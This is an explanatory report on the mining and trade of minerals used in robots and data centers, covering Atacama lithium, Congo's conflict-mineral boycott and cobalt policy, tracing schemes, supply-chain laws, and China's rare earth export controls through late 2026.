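Moran and colleagues found in *Relic groundwater and prolonged drought* (2022) that lithium companies used less than 10% of the fresh water taken from the Atacama basin. They saw no link between brine pumping and changes in surface water, and thought drought and other water users mattered more. The carmaker BMW and the chemical company BASF, which both have an interest in lithium, funded the work.

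Gutiérrez and colleagues (2022) found that two of the three flamingo species at the Atacama salt flat had declined by 10 to 12% in 11 years, and linked the declines to lithium mining. They found no such decline across the wider region. In 2024, University of Chile researchers used satellite radar to show that the part of the flat where companies pump brine was sinking by 1 to 2 cm a year. This suggests that companies are removing brine faster than nature replaces it, but it doesn't show that villages are losing fresh water.

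Copper mines need water mainly to process ore. Some have reduced their use of scarce groundwater by pumping desalinated seawater up from the coast, which takes a lot of electricity. Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, made this switch around 2020.

Chile and Argentina have both ratified an International Labour Organization treaty that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples before allowing mining on their land. The consultation must aim for agreement, but the treaty generally doesn't give communities a veto. In 2016, the lithium company Albemarle agreed to pay Atacameño communities 3.5% of its sales from the salt flat, though the payments don't prove that every community wanted the mine.

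### Does cobalt get too much of the attention?

The people most at risk, and the gaps in the evidence, differ from place to place.

| Place | Share of world supply | Who faces the most harm | Best evidence | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kachin | about 57% of Dy and Tb (2023) | workers and neighbors | water tests, satellite images | number of workers, injuries and illnesses |
| Rubaya | about 15% of tantalum | workers | interviews, UN investigations | reliable death tolls |
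| Xinjiang | unclear | workers | supply chain research | free interviews with workers |
| Chile and Argentina | over a quarter of lithium (2024) | neighbors | satellite and water measurements | long-term effect on fresh water |

Making ten million humanoid robots a year would use about 12% of the world's heavy rare earths but less than 1% of its cobalt, so it would affect rare earth mining in Kachin much more than cobalt mining in Congo. Cobalt still deserves attention because so many people in Congo mine it by hand.

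A robot maker can avoid cobalt by choosing a different battery, but it can't avoid metal from Myanmar just by asking for magnets made without it. Chinese refineries mix ore from different sources, and industry insiders told EarthRights that they would not believe a supplier who claimed to have excluded ore from Myanmar.

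## Do bans, audits and formal mining zones help miners?

After electronics companies stopped buying tin, tantalum and tungsten from eastern Congo in 2011, infant deaths near the mines appear to have risen sharply, and violence increased around gold mines. Formal mining zones seem to make digging safer, but they have been few and short-lived. Tracing schemes have probably weakened armed groups' control of some mines, though smugglers often evade them. Few laws require a robot maker to find out who mined its metals, and hardly any apply to rare earths from Myanmar.

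### What happened when buyers left eastern Congo

In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Its Section 1502 requires companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbors, and to publish what they find. Companies may still buy the metals. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, a company faces no sanction even if it discovers that its purchases supported armed groups.

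Many companies nevertheless decided that avoiding the region was easier than investigating it. Congo's president banned artisanal mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. In April 2011, a coalition of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their metal had not funded the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin also stopped buying there. Some Chinese buyers kept buying but paid much less.

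The boycott barely affected gold, which is easy to smuggle and goes mostly to jewelry markets the law doesn't cover. It also didn't affect tin and tantalum mines elsewhere in Congo. Researchers could therefore compare people who lost their buyers with similar people who did not.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, made this comparison for infant deaths. They used a 2013 health survey that asked mothers whether and when any of their children had died. The affected villages were inside the zone that the policy targeted and within 20 km of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine. A comparison of this kind, called a triple difference, estimates the effect as:

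(change near mines − change far from mines, inside the zone) − (the same difference outside the zone)

The first difference removes anything that affected the whole zone, such as a bad harvest. The second removes anything that affected all mining villages, such as a change in metal prices.

Parker and colleagues estimate that the policy raised infant mortality from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births. They found no such effect near gold mines. Mortality also rose near mines that armed groups had never controlled, so the boycott hurt families who had not been funding those groups. Mothers near the affected mines seem to have bought fewer health goods, such as bed nets.

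To make up for those deaths by reducing fighting, the law would have had to prevent an estimated 116 violent incidents near an infant's village in the first year of life. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived near that many incidents.

The effect is so large that it deserves some suspicion. The figure of 146 deaths per 1,000 is an estimate that adds 86 extra deaths to the earlier average, based on what the comparison villages suggest would have happened. Infant mortality fell near mines outside the zone while metal prices were high, so part of the 86 may be an improvement that the affected villages missed. Mothers misremembering dates and families moving away could also distort the result.

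Another objection is that the Congolese government, not Congress, imposed the 2010 ban. Parker and colleagues think the ban was probably a response to the American law, while some scholars suspect that the government wanted to clear land for industrial mines. The government's motive affects how much to blame Congress, but it matters less for predicting what happens when miners suddenly can't sell their ore.

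### Why fighting moved to the gold mines

*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) examined monthly violence in 70 territories of eastern Congo from 2004 to 2015. The policy affected 27 of them. An earlier study by Parker and Vadheim used 659 mining sites and stopped in 2012. The 2018 study used 2,282 sites, including many that had been too remote or dangerous for the first mapping teams.

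The table shows their results for an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, about 47. The last column applies the estimated increase to the probability before the law.

| Event | Chance in a given month before the law | Estimated increase | Chance after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 12.7% | 44% | 18% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 28% | 15% |
| Looting | 3.7% | 51% | 6% |

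In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, battles and looting more than doubled. Territories without gold mines saw no significant increase in any of the three.

The likely explanation is that armed groups had been living off regular taxes on miners. A group that expects to tax the same people next month has some reason not to rob them of everything. When the tin and tantalum trade shrank, so did this income, and the groups fought over gold mines or looted civilians instead. Looting fell slightly in territories with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but Stoop and colleagues point out that it may not have fallen per person, presumably because people had left.

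The study's method is valid only if violence in the two groups of territories would have followed similar paths without the law. Its biggest weakness is that a war broke out inside the affected area. The M23 rebels captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012, and their rebellion had causes besides minerals. M23 could explain some of the overall rise in violence, but it is a weaker explanation for why the rise was concentrated around gold.

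Later studies have similar results for gold but conflicting results for the other metals. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to 2022 and found that violent events became 69% more likely in affected territories with an average number of gold mines, with no clear change around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Baik and colleagues (2024) had found that violence fell around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Rockmore and colleagues object that Baik's team dated the policy from 2014, when companies first had to file reports, although buyers had left three years earlier.

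That objection is fair, but Baik's team gets some support from one of the checks by Rockmore and colleagues. Their results table shows lower violence in the territories with the fewest and the most tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, relative to affected territories generally, although their text describes the same results as increases.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had reached much the same conclusion in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). It found no evidence that the SEC's rule had reduced violence and some evidence that the rule had spread violence toward gold mines. The SEC disputed parts of the method, and GAO made adjustments that barely changed the results. Rockmore's team used the same data, period and basic model as GAO, and its paper's acknowledgments include the GAO official in charge of the report, so the two studies are best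 treated as one piece of evidence.

### Mutoshi and the promise of formal zones

A formal zone lets miners dig legally if they follow safety rules and sell through approved channels. The best-known trial began in 2018 at Mutoshi, near Kolwezi, on land where the mining company Chemaf held the permit. The commodity trader Trafigura bought the cobalt, and the American nonprofit Pact helped run the site.

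The companies fenced the area and checked people at the gate to keep children out. Machines removed the top layers of soil so that miners could work in shallow open pits, where a collapse is less likely to bury anyone than in a tunnel. Miners received protective equipment. Women could work at the site, which is unusual in Congo.

The effect on income is much less certain. Supporters reported that women earned more and had steadier work, but nobody compared the miners with a similar group elsewhere. Miners had to sell to Chemaf even if a depot offered more. Kara later found some improvements at Mutoshi, but also child labor and unpaid wages.

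The partners suspended the pilot in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and did not restart it. Chemaf went on to develop an industrial mine there. A basic problem with formal zones on company land is that miners can stay only as long as the company has no better use for the deposit.

Permanent zones would need good ore that no company already controls, and there is little of it. Hardly any artisanal sites are in official zones, so people go where the ore is. Miningmx's *Illegal miners return to Eurasian Resources' Congo cobalt site* (2026) reports that in August 2026, miners accompanied by armed men in uniform occupied part of Metalkol, a large industrial cobalt operation near Kolwezi. The government now wants companies to agree to organized digging on their land, according to Kavanagh and Lee's *Congo eyes deals with cobalt producers to tackle illegal mining*.

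### What the state buyer has bought

Congo created a state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt (EGC), in 2019 to buy hand-mined cobalt. EGC did not present its first 1,000 tonnes of traceable cobalt until November 2025, according to Creamer Media's *Congo produces first 1 000 t of traceable artisanal cobalt*. Kavanagh and Lee report that it had shipped 4,125 tonnes by the end of April 2026 from Kamilombe and Menuiserie, two sites near Kolwezi. A subsidiary of the Chinese company Chengtun processes the ore.

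In August, an EGC adviser said the company had shipped 3,995 tonnes of cobalt so far in 2026, according to Kitco's *Congo's EGC eyes battery-maker deals after filling cobalt quotas, executive says* (2026). The two totals overlap, so they can't be added. The August figure is about 4% of the 96,600 tonnes that Congo originally planned to let all producers export in 2026. At 0.25 kg per robot, it would still be enough for about 16 million humanoids.

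EGC says it sets prices by the weight of the load, its metal content and any by-products, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *Конголезская EGC сообщила о возобновлении торговли медью и кобальтом через центр Musompo* (2026). It gave no price per tonne. Even under a fair formula, diggers could be badly paid if they cannot check the measured metal content, or if a cooperative or landowner takes a large share first.

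Competition among buyers could protect artisanal miners, but Congo is restricting it. The regulator can take export quotas away from companies that process artisanal cobalt, with exceptions for EGC and one other company, according to IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*. In December 2025, the mines minister also ordered businesses that process and sell artisanal copper and cobalt to stop work and certify where their ore came from (Reuters' *Congo halts artisanal copper and cobalt processing amid corruption crackdown* (2025)). Both measures make smuggling harder, but they also leave miners with fewer legal buyers.

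Selling legally can be inconvenient for miners. EGC's main trading center, Musompo, opened in 2023 but was barely used because it was far from many mines and sellers faced paperwork and numerous fees. It reopened on October 26, 2026, and EGC bought about 100 truckloads in the first week. The authorities had seized some of that ore, so the total overstates how much ore miners chose to sell there.

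Congo suspended all cobalt exports again from November 30, including artisanal cobalt, because prices had fallen (allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026)). allAfrica reports that EGC has promised to keep buying. EGC will presumably have to store the cobalt and wait for its money, so it can keep buying only as long as its cash reserves last.

### How tracing works, and where smuggled ore gets in

Tracing schemes for tin, tantalum and tungsten try to track each bag from the mine to the smelter. Inspectors first approve a mine as free of armed groups and child labor. A government agent at the mine then weighs each bag and attaches a numbered tag. Another agent adds a second tag when a trader combines or processes the ore, and the exporter passes the records on. The smelter checks that the tags and weights match, and outside auditors check the smelter.

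Auditors focus on smelters because there are far fewer of them than mines. A Congolese official told Rockmore and colleagues that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for gold and the three tagged metals. Once a smelter has melted together ore from many places, nobody can tell where a particular piece of metal came from.

The tagging system is most vulnerable before anyone attaches the first tag. A smuggler can carry ore from a rebel-run mine to an approved mine and bribe an agent to tag it there. The bag then has genuine papers all the way to the smelter. Smugglers can also take the ore to Rwanda, as they do with ore from Rubaya. GAO reports that UN experts have documented both methods. In 2022, Global Witness accused ITSCI, the main tagging scheme, of letting through large amounts of ore from unapproved mines. ITSCI rejected the accusation.

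An auditor could catch some of this by comparing a mine's recorded output with the number of people digging there. A small mine that suddenly triples its output has probably started tagging somebody else's ore. But an auditor who visits only the smelter sees a complete set of tags and has no reason to be suspicious.

Tracing has still probably done some good. UN experts say it has given armed groups fewer opportunities to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten. A 2023 survey by the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 35% of mines producing these metals, compared with 55% of gold mines. Tracing may explain part of the gap, but gold would attract more interference anyway because even a small, easily carried amount is worth a lot. Some mines also became safer because industrial companies took them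 over and brought in guards, which usually means that the artisanal miners had to leave.

Many companies at the far end of the chain still don't know where their metals come from. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. Among companies that went beyond a preliminary inquiry, an estimated 62% could not determine the source, up from 53% a year earlier.

### Which laws reach a robot maker or a data center?

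| Law | What it covers | Robot maker | Data center operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1502 | tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold | if it reports to the SEC | for products it sells, generally not its own servers | in force, weakly enforced |
| US forced-labor import law | any goods with inputs from Xinjiang | if it imports robots or parts into the US | if it imports equipment | in force since 2022 |
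| EU battery regulation | cobalt, lithium, nickel, natural graphite | if it sells robots with batteries in the EU and is large enough | mostly through its battery suppliers | due diligence starts in August 2027 |
| EU forced-labor ban | any product | if it sells in the EU | mostly through its suppliers | starts in December 2027 |
| EU corporate due diligence directive | abuses across the supply chain | only the very largest | the largest cloud companies | starts in July 2029 |

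Section 1502 applies to Tesla but not to a robot startup that doesn't have to report to the SEC. Companies had to file their reports for 2025 by June 1, 2026. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) explains that they must still inquire in good faith about their minerals' country of origin, but that the SEC staff's 2017 relief from enforcement of some due diligence requirements still applies. The staff introduced it after a court ruled that the government could not make companies declare that their products had not been found to be "conflict free".

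Section 1502 does not cover cobalt, so injured miners and their families turned to a US law against human trafficking, which allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that uses forced labor. In December 2019, the group International Rights Advocates helped them sue Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the companies knew about the abuses and kept buying cobalt.

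A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2024. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs had suffered real injuries and could seek damages. But they ruled that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain is not "participation in a venture" with the people who ran the mines. A robot maker that buys finished battery packs would be even better protected than the five defendants, because it is further removed from the mines. The same group sued Apple again in November 2025, this time under a local consumer-protection law. Apple has always denied such allegations, according to 9to5Mac.

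The US law on Xinjiang is much tougher because customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly there involved forced labor. To get a shipment released, the importer must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labor was involved, or that nothing in the shipment came from the region. The government named lithium and copper as priorities for enforcement in 2025. A supplier can still satisfy the law by sending metal from outside Xinjiang to the United States and selling Xinjiang metal to other countries, which does not help the workers there.

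Europe's laws are broader, but lawmakers keep delaying or narrowing them. In 2025, the EU postponed the due diligence part of its battery regulation by two years. In December 2025, lawmakers agreed to limit the corporate due diligence directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the original version. They also agreed to drop a common EU rule on when victims can sue. The EU's own conflict minerals law covers companies that import metal and ore, but not those that import finished robots.

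Heavy rare earths from Kachin, the minerals for which robots matter most, have the least protection. They fall outside Section 1502, the Xinjiang law and the battery regulation. The corporate directive could cover them from 2029. The EU's forced-labor ban could also apply if investigators showed that a particular magnet contained metal produced with forced labor, but this is very hard once refineries have mixed the ore.

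### Buy elsewhere, or stay and pay for improvements?

A company that stops buying also stops paying the people who abuse miners. The M23 rebel army taxes Rubaya's coltan, and buyers can't reform a mine it controls. In Xinjiang, the state pressures people to work, so paying a higher price would reward employers without making workers freer to quit. The threat of losing buyers also gives mine owners a reason to change. Campaigns and worried buyers came before both the tagging schemes and the Mutoshi pilot, and a company that promised to stay regardless would lose that influence.

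But most people who dig cobalt do it because they have no other income, and losing a buyer doesn't give them another job. The infant mortality study suggests that losing buyers can lead to more infant deaths. Robot makers could also easily afford to pay more. At the average 2024 price, the cobalt in a high-nickel robot battery costs about $9, so paying double would add about $9 to a robot with $35,000 worth of parts. The difficulty is getting the extra money to the miners without traders, landowners and police taking it first.

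The evidence favors continuing to buy Congo's cobalt, as long as buyers pay for safer sites and let independent inspectors visit without notice. It favors leaving Xinjiang, because inspections there are worthless. Rubaya is a harder case because buying its coltan helps fund a war, while the last boycott of the region hurt miners' families and did not end the fighting. Companies that leave should at least expect that harm and help pay for food, clinics or other work.

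If enough carmakers and robot makers switch to cobalt-free batteries, even just to save money, cobalt miners lose income as they would in a boycott. Miners who can dig copper-rich ore instead will be better protected than eastern Congo's tin miners were in 2011.

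## How have governments used mineral exports as leverage?

China has restricted mineral exports during several disputes with Japan and the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories stopped production within two months, and the US later withdrew some of its newest restrictions on China, though it has kept its controls on the most advanced AI chips. China announced much broader rules in October 2025 but has suspended them until January 10, 2027. This kind of pressure works best over a few months, before buyers can find other suppliers or redesign their products.

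### How a license can stop a factory

An export license is a government permit that a seller needs for each shipment of a controlled good. To export dysprosium magnets, a Chinese company must apply to the Ministry of Commerce with its sales contract and documents naming the final user and intended use. Officials have 45 working days to decide. In 2025, some foreign buyers complained that the forms required technical details they considered trade secrets.

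Officials can stop a factory by delaying an export license. If a carmaker has six weeks' worth of magnets when it orders more, and the license review takes nine weeks and shipping takes four, the factory stands idle for seven weeks even though China approves the order. One missing motor can hold up a whole car or robot. If a robot maker needs five separately licensed shipments and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 59%.

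Licenses are also more flexible than a ban. Officials can speed up approvals for one country and slow them down for another without changing the law, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate or caused by an overworked office.

### China and Japan in 2010

In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands both countries claim. Japanese traders soon reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earth shipments, and the disruption lasted about two months. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports, before its factories could have run short, so the episode is weak evidence that withholding minerals forces a government to give in.

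China's export quotas probably had a greater effect on world prices. China had already cut its 2010 quota by about 40% from the year before. By August 2011, dysprosium oxide cost 26 times as much as in January 2009. Buyers then used less, and Chinese exporters didn't fill their quotas in 2011 and 2012. By 2015, the price had fallen by almost 90% from its peak. The lasting effect was on Japan, where government and industry worked together to cut total rare earth demand to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA.

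The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China argued that the quotas conserved a limited resource and reduced pollution. The WTO's judges ruled against it in 2014, finding that the quotas favored manufacturers in China over those abroad. China abolished them in January 2015, when rare earths were already cheap again. A second case would be harder to win, because China now justifies its export licenses as national security measures, and WTO rules have a broad exception for those.

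### Gallium, germanium and the first chip controls

The link between mineral and chip export controls became clearer after October 2022, when the US restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In August 2023, China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. Exports almost stopped at first, then partly recovered as officials approved applications.

China banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers in December 2024, a day after the US tightened its chip rules again. Antimony goes into flame retardants, ammunition and some semiconductors. Two months later, China added controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum, according to IEA records. The number of mineral categories under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023. By the spring of 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China,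 and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA.

Traders widely evaded China's ban on antimony sales to the US. The US imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good deal of it was probably rerouted Chinese metal.

### The April 2025 licenses

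On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers their compounds and the magnets that contain them. It applies to exports to every country, including those that had no part in the tariff dispute.

China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). That averages about 4,800 tonnes a month, but in May 2025 China exported only about 1,240. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift hatchback in Japan. In early June, European parts makers said that China had approved only about a quarter of their suppliers' applications for export licences.

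Exports recovered in June and July, but the European parts makers' association still reported inconsistent approvals, according to Sadden (2026) of S&P Global. Prices also stayed high, and at times in 2025 some of these rare earths cost six times as much in Europe as in China.

Tesla's Optimus was the best-known robot affected. Musk told investors in April 2025 that the magnet shortage had affected production because the actuators in the robot's arms use permanent magnets. He said China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. He didn't say how many robots Tesla failed to build, but the number was probably small because the company was making so few at the time.

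### What China announced in October 2025

On October 9, 2025, China extended its controls to goods made in other countries. Two of the new rules, in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), closely resemble American ones. (MOFCOM is the Ministry of Commerce.)

- A foreign company would need China's permission to export a listed item if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The equivalent US threshold for American content is usually 25%, though it can be lower.
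- It would also need permission if it made a listed item using Chinese rare earths and Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology. The US has a similar rule for chips made abroad with American technology.

The listed items include neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, samarium-cobalt magnets, and parts that contain either type of magnet. They also include sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chip factories knock atoms to coat silicon wafers. Neodymium magnets without heavy rare earths are not on the list, which gives robot makers another reason to want them.

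Each seller would have to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese rare earth content. A Korean company that made motors with Chinese magnets, for example, would need a permit to sell them to an American robot maker, which might need another to sell its robots in Germany. The ministry's text requires a permit for exports and only a declaration for other transfers, though the IEA describes the rule as also applying to goods traded within a country.

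It is unclear whether a whole robot would count, because the notice doesn't specify which price to use. A typical humanoid contains 57 g of dysprosium, which takes about 65 g of dysprosium oxide to make. At the average 2025 price, that oxide costs about $16, which is less than 0.05% of $35,000 worth of parts and below the threshold. But dysprosium oxide cost about $4,100 a kilogram in North America on October 30, 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article that cites S&P Global. At that price, the oxide costs about $270, or 0.8% of the parts. A separate actuator would cross the threshold more easily, because magnets make up more of its value.

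The ministry's text also confirms that advanced chips and some AI research would get special treatment.

| Buyer or use | How officials would decide |
|---|---|
| Foreign militaries, and companies on China's control or watch lists | refuse in principle |
| Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or other military uses | refuse in principle |
| Making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers | case by case |
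| Equipment and materials for making or testing those chips | case by case |
| Research on AI with potential military uses | case by case |
| Medical emergencies and disaster relief | no permit, but report the export within ten working days |

Leading AI chips are well below 14 nanometers, so the chip rule covers the factories that make them. The AI rule is narrower, covering only research with potential military uses. But it overlaps with the rule against exports that might improve military capabilities, so officials could refuse an application to export for such research or consider it on its merits. Law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*, compares the special review to US restrictions on China's chip industry.

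Other rules announced that day closed gaps in the April controls. Many magnet makers had started replacing the restricted metals with holmium, so China added holmium to the list, along with erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. It also restricted refining equipment, several battery materials and the equipment for making them. Chinese citizens would need a license to help foreign companies mine or refine rare earths or make magnets. These rules would have made it harder both to buy from the existing supply chain and to build one outside China.

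The controls on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, but on November 7 China suspended the October rules for a year, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025).

### The bargain over minerals and chips

The suspension was part of a deal that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached in South Korea. Ten days before China announced the October rules, the US had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. This "affiliates rule" would have cut many Chinese companies off from American technology. China's notice contains a matching rule for subsidiaries that a listed company controls.

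| Period | New US measures | New Chinese measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | tariffs; limits on Nvidia's H20 AI chip, chip design software and jet engine parts | licenses for seven rare earths and magnets | US lowered tariffs and eased the other limits; China approved more licenses |
| September–November 2025 | affiliates rule; threat of an extra 100% tariff | October rules | US dropped the threat, cut a tariff and suspended the affiliates rule; China suspended the October rules |
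| November 2026 | none traded | none traded | both extended the suspensions for two months |

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that permission to sell the H20 chip was part of the deal over magnets. Mostly, though, each side got the other to withdraw a recent measure and kept its older ones. China still requires the April licenses, and the US still restricts the most powerful AI chips.

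A possible exception came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip that older rules had blocked, to China. Fear of losing access to rare earths may have influenced the decision. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and the US government was to receive 25% of the revenue, so it is hard to know how much minerals mattered.

### Which controls apply in December 2026

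China extended its suspension of the October rules on November 9, 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

| Chinese control | Status on December 5, 2026 |
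|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium, all countries (2023) | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers (2024) | suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military (2024) | in force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths and magnets, all countries (April 2025) | in force |
| Rules on foreign-made goods, five more rare earths, equipment and battery materials (October 2025) | suspended until January 10, 2027 |
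| Tighter controls on dual-use goods for Japan (January 2026) | in force |
| Permit ban for ten US companies (June 2026) | in force |

On November 24, China extended its suspension of gallium export controls but kept its ban on supplying the US military with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

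The suspensions matter less to robot makers than the April licenses, which cover the dysprosium and terbium in their magnets. SMM's *China Rare Earth Export Review* reports that exports of these two metals were about 60% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It puts the average export price of dysprosium oxide at $312 a kilogram, 30 to 40% above the price inside China. But S&P Global put the North American price at $2,000 in April, ten times the Chinese price. The figures most likely differ because SMM tracks licensed shipments, while S&P Global tracks what American buyers pay when they can't rely on getting a license.

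The ten companies that China barred from receiving dual-use goods on June 22 include MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which makes magnets. Their Chinese suppliers could previously apply for licenses, but officials will now refuse them, which amounts to a complete ban, according to Sadden. The two companies are among the most likely to replace Chinese supplies, and the ban could slow them if they need Chinese heavy rare earths or other controlled goods. In November, China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities, but those are from an earlier list, issued in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

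Japan faces the tightest restrictions. SMM reports that China approved almost no licenses to export high-performance magnets to Japan in the first half of 2026. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the same period, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

The pressure also worries companies that have not run short of rare earths. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has asked suppliers about factory-automation equipment whose motors contain no rare earths. Three industry executives described the request to Reuters, and one said TSMC feared supply disruptions from China, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026). Asking suppliers is only a first step, and there is no sign that TSMC has stopped production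 for lack of magnets.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that new US restrictions on AI chips had caused friction before the meeting. As of December 5, China had not responded to the restrictions by ending its suspensions. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami later in December, before the January deadlines.

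### China's reasons

The stated purpose of Notice 61 is to protect national security and interests. When China listed the ten American companies, it also cited its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Ministry of Commerce, told Global Times that the controls help prevent international instability and give companies time to prepare for changes in supply. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) says tighter oversight protects strategic resources.

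Some of China's controls fit the security explanation well. Dysprosium magnets go into missiles and fighter jets, and China kept its ban on sales to the US military while relaxing the rules for other American buyers. The US also cites national security when it restricts chips.

China seems to use its export controls for bargaining as well as security, even if it originally wrote them for security reasons. Security alone doesn't explain why it suspends them for two months or a year at a time, on the same days as the US suspends its own. In October 2026, a ministry spokesperson offered to trade one set of licenses for another, saying China was ready to keep helping European companies get rare earth licenses and hoped Europe would help resolve license cases involving Chinese companies.

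### Congo's cobalt ban

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has restricted cobalt exports mainly to raise prices. It banned them in February 2025, replaced the ban with quotas in October, and set the 2026 limit at 96,600 tonnes, about 44% of what the country mined in 2024.

The IEA reports that cobalt prices rose by around 130% by early 2026, largely because of these restrictions. If Congo sold 44% as much cobalt at 2.3 times the price, it would earn about the same as before:

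0.44 × 2.3 ≈ 1.0

It would also keep more than half of its cobalt to sell later. This calculation makes the policy look somewhat better than it is because it starts from an unusually low price. It also leaves out the cost of storing the cobalt that mines keep producing along with copper.

Congo's restrictions mostly affect refiners in China, which buy most of its cobalt. A poorer country that controls enough of the ore can therefore put pressure on the country that dominates refining. But Congo's position is weaker than China's in heavy rare earths, because battery makers can switch to cells without cobalt and Indonesia also produces the metal. Prices fell again in 2026, and Congo suspended exports once more on November 30. Zimbabwe has restricted lithium exports and Mozambique has restricted graphite exports, though neither has a market share close to Congo's.

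### What the $6.5 trillion estimate measures

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of production a year outside China would be at risk if China fully enforced the rules it announced in October 2025. That is about a thousand times the value of all the rare earths sold worldwide, because the estimate counts the full value of the products that depend on them. A $40,000 car counts as $40,000, even if the controlled metals in its motors cost only a few dollars.

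Cars account for over $3 trillion of the total. Cars, other transport and electronics together make up almost 85%, according to *Study*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an American industry group. It also puts the US share of the car industry's losses at more than 40%, or over $1.2 trillion. The IEA puts total US exposure at just over $1.5 trillion, so most of it is in cars. Data centers are also on the list of vulnerable sectors.

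The estimate is best read as the value of production that could stop in the worst case, although the IEA sometimes calls these amounts "potential direct economic losses", which makes them sound more like a forecast. Actual losses could be smaller because a license requirement doesn't stop all exports, and companies can use up stocks, buy elsewhere or change their designs. A factory that closes also stops buying steel and electricity, so lost sales are larger than lost income.

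The spring of 2025 provides a rough test. A loss of $6.5 trillion a year is about $540 billion a month. Magnet exports in May were about three quarters below their 2024 average, so if production had fallen in proportion, the world outside China would have lost around $400 billion in goods that month. In fact, a handful of factories closed for a week or two and others slowed production. A longer stoppage would do more harm per month as stocks ran out, so this test shows how long stocks can delay the damage, but not what a full year without exports would cost.

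### Smugglers, stocks and new suppliers

Anyone who can get metal out of China can profit from higher prices abroad. In April 2026, terbium oxide cost $896 a kilogram in China and $4,700 in North America, according to S&P Global. A smuggler with 20 kg in a suitcase could have made about $76,000 before expenses. Yet the North American price rose to about $8,100 by the end of October, so smugglers evidently don't bring out enough to meet demand. Smuggling magnets is less useful because each is made for a particular motor.

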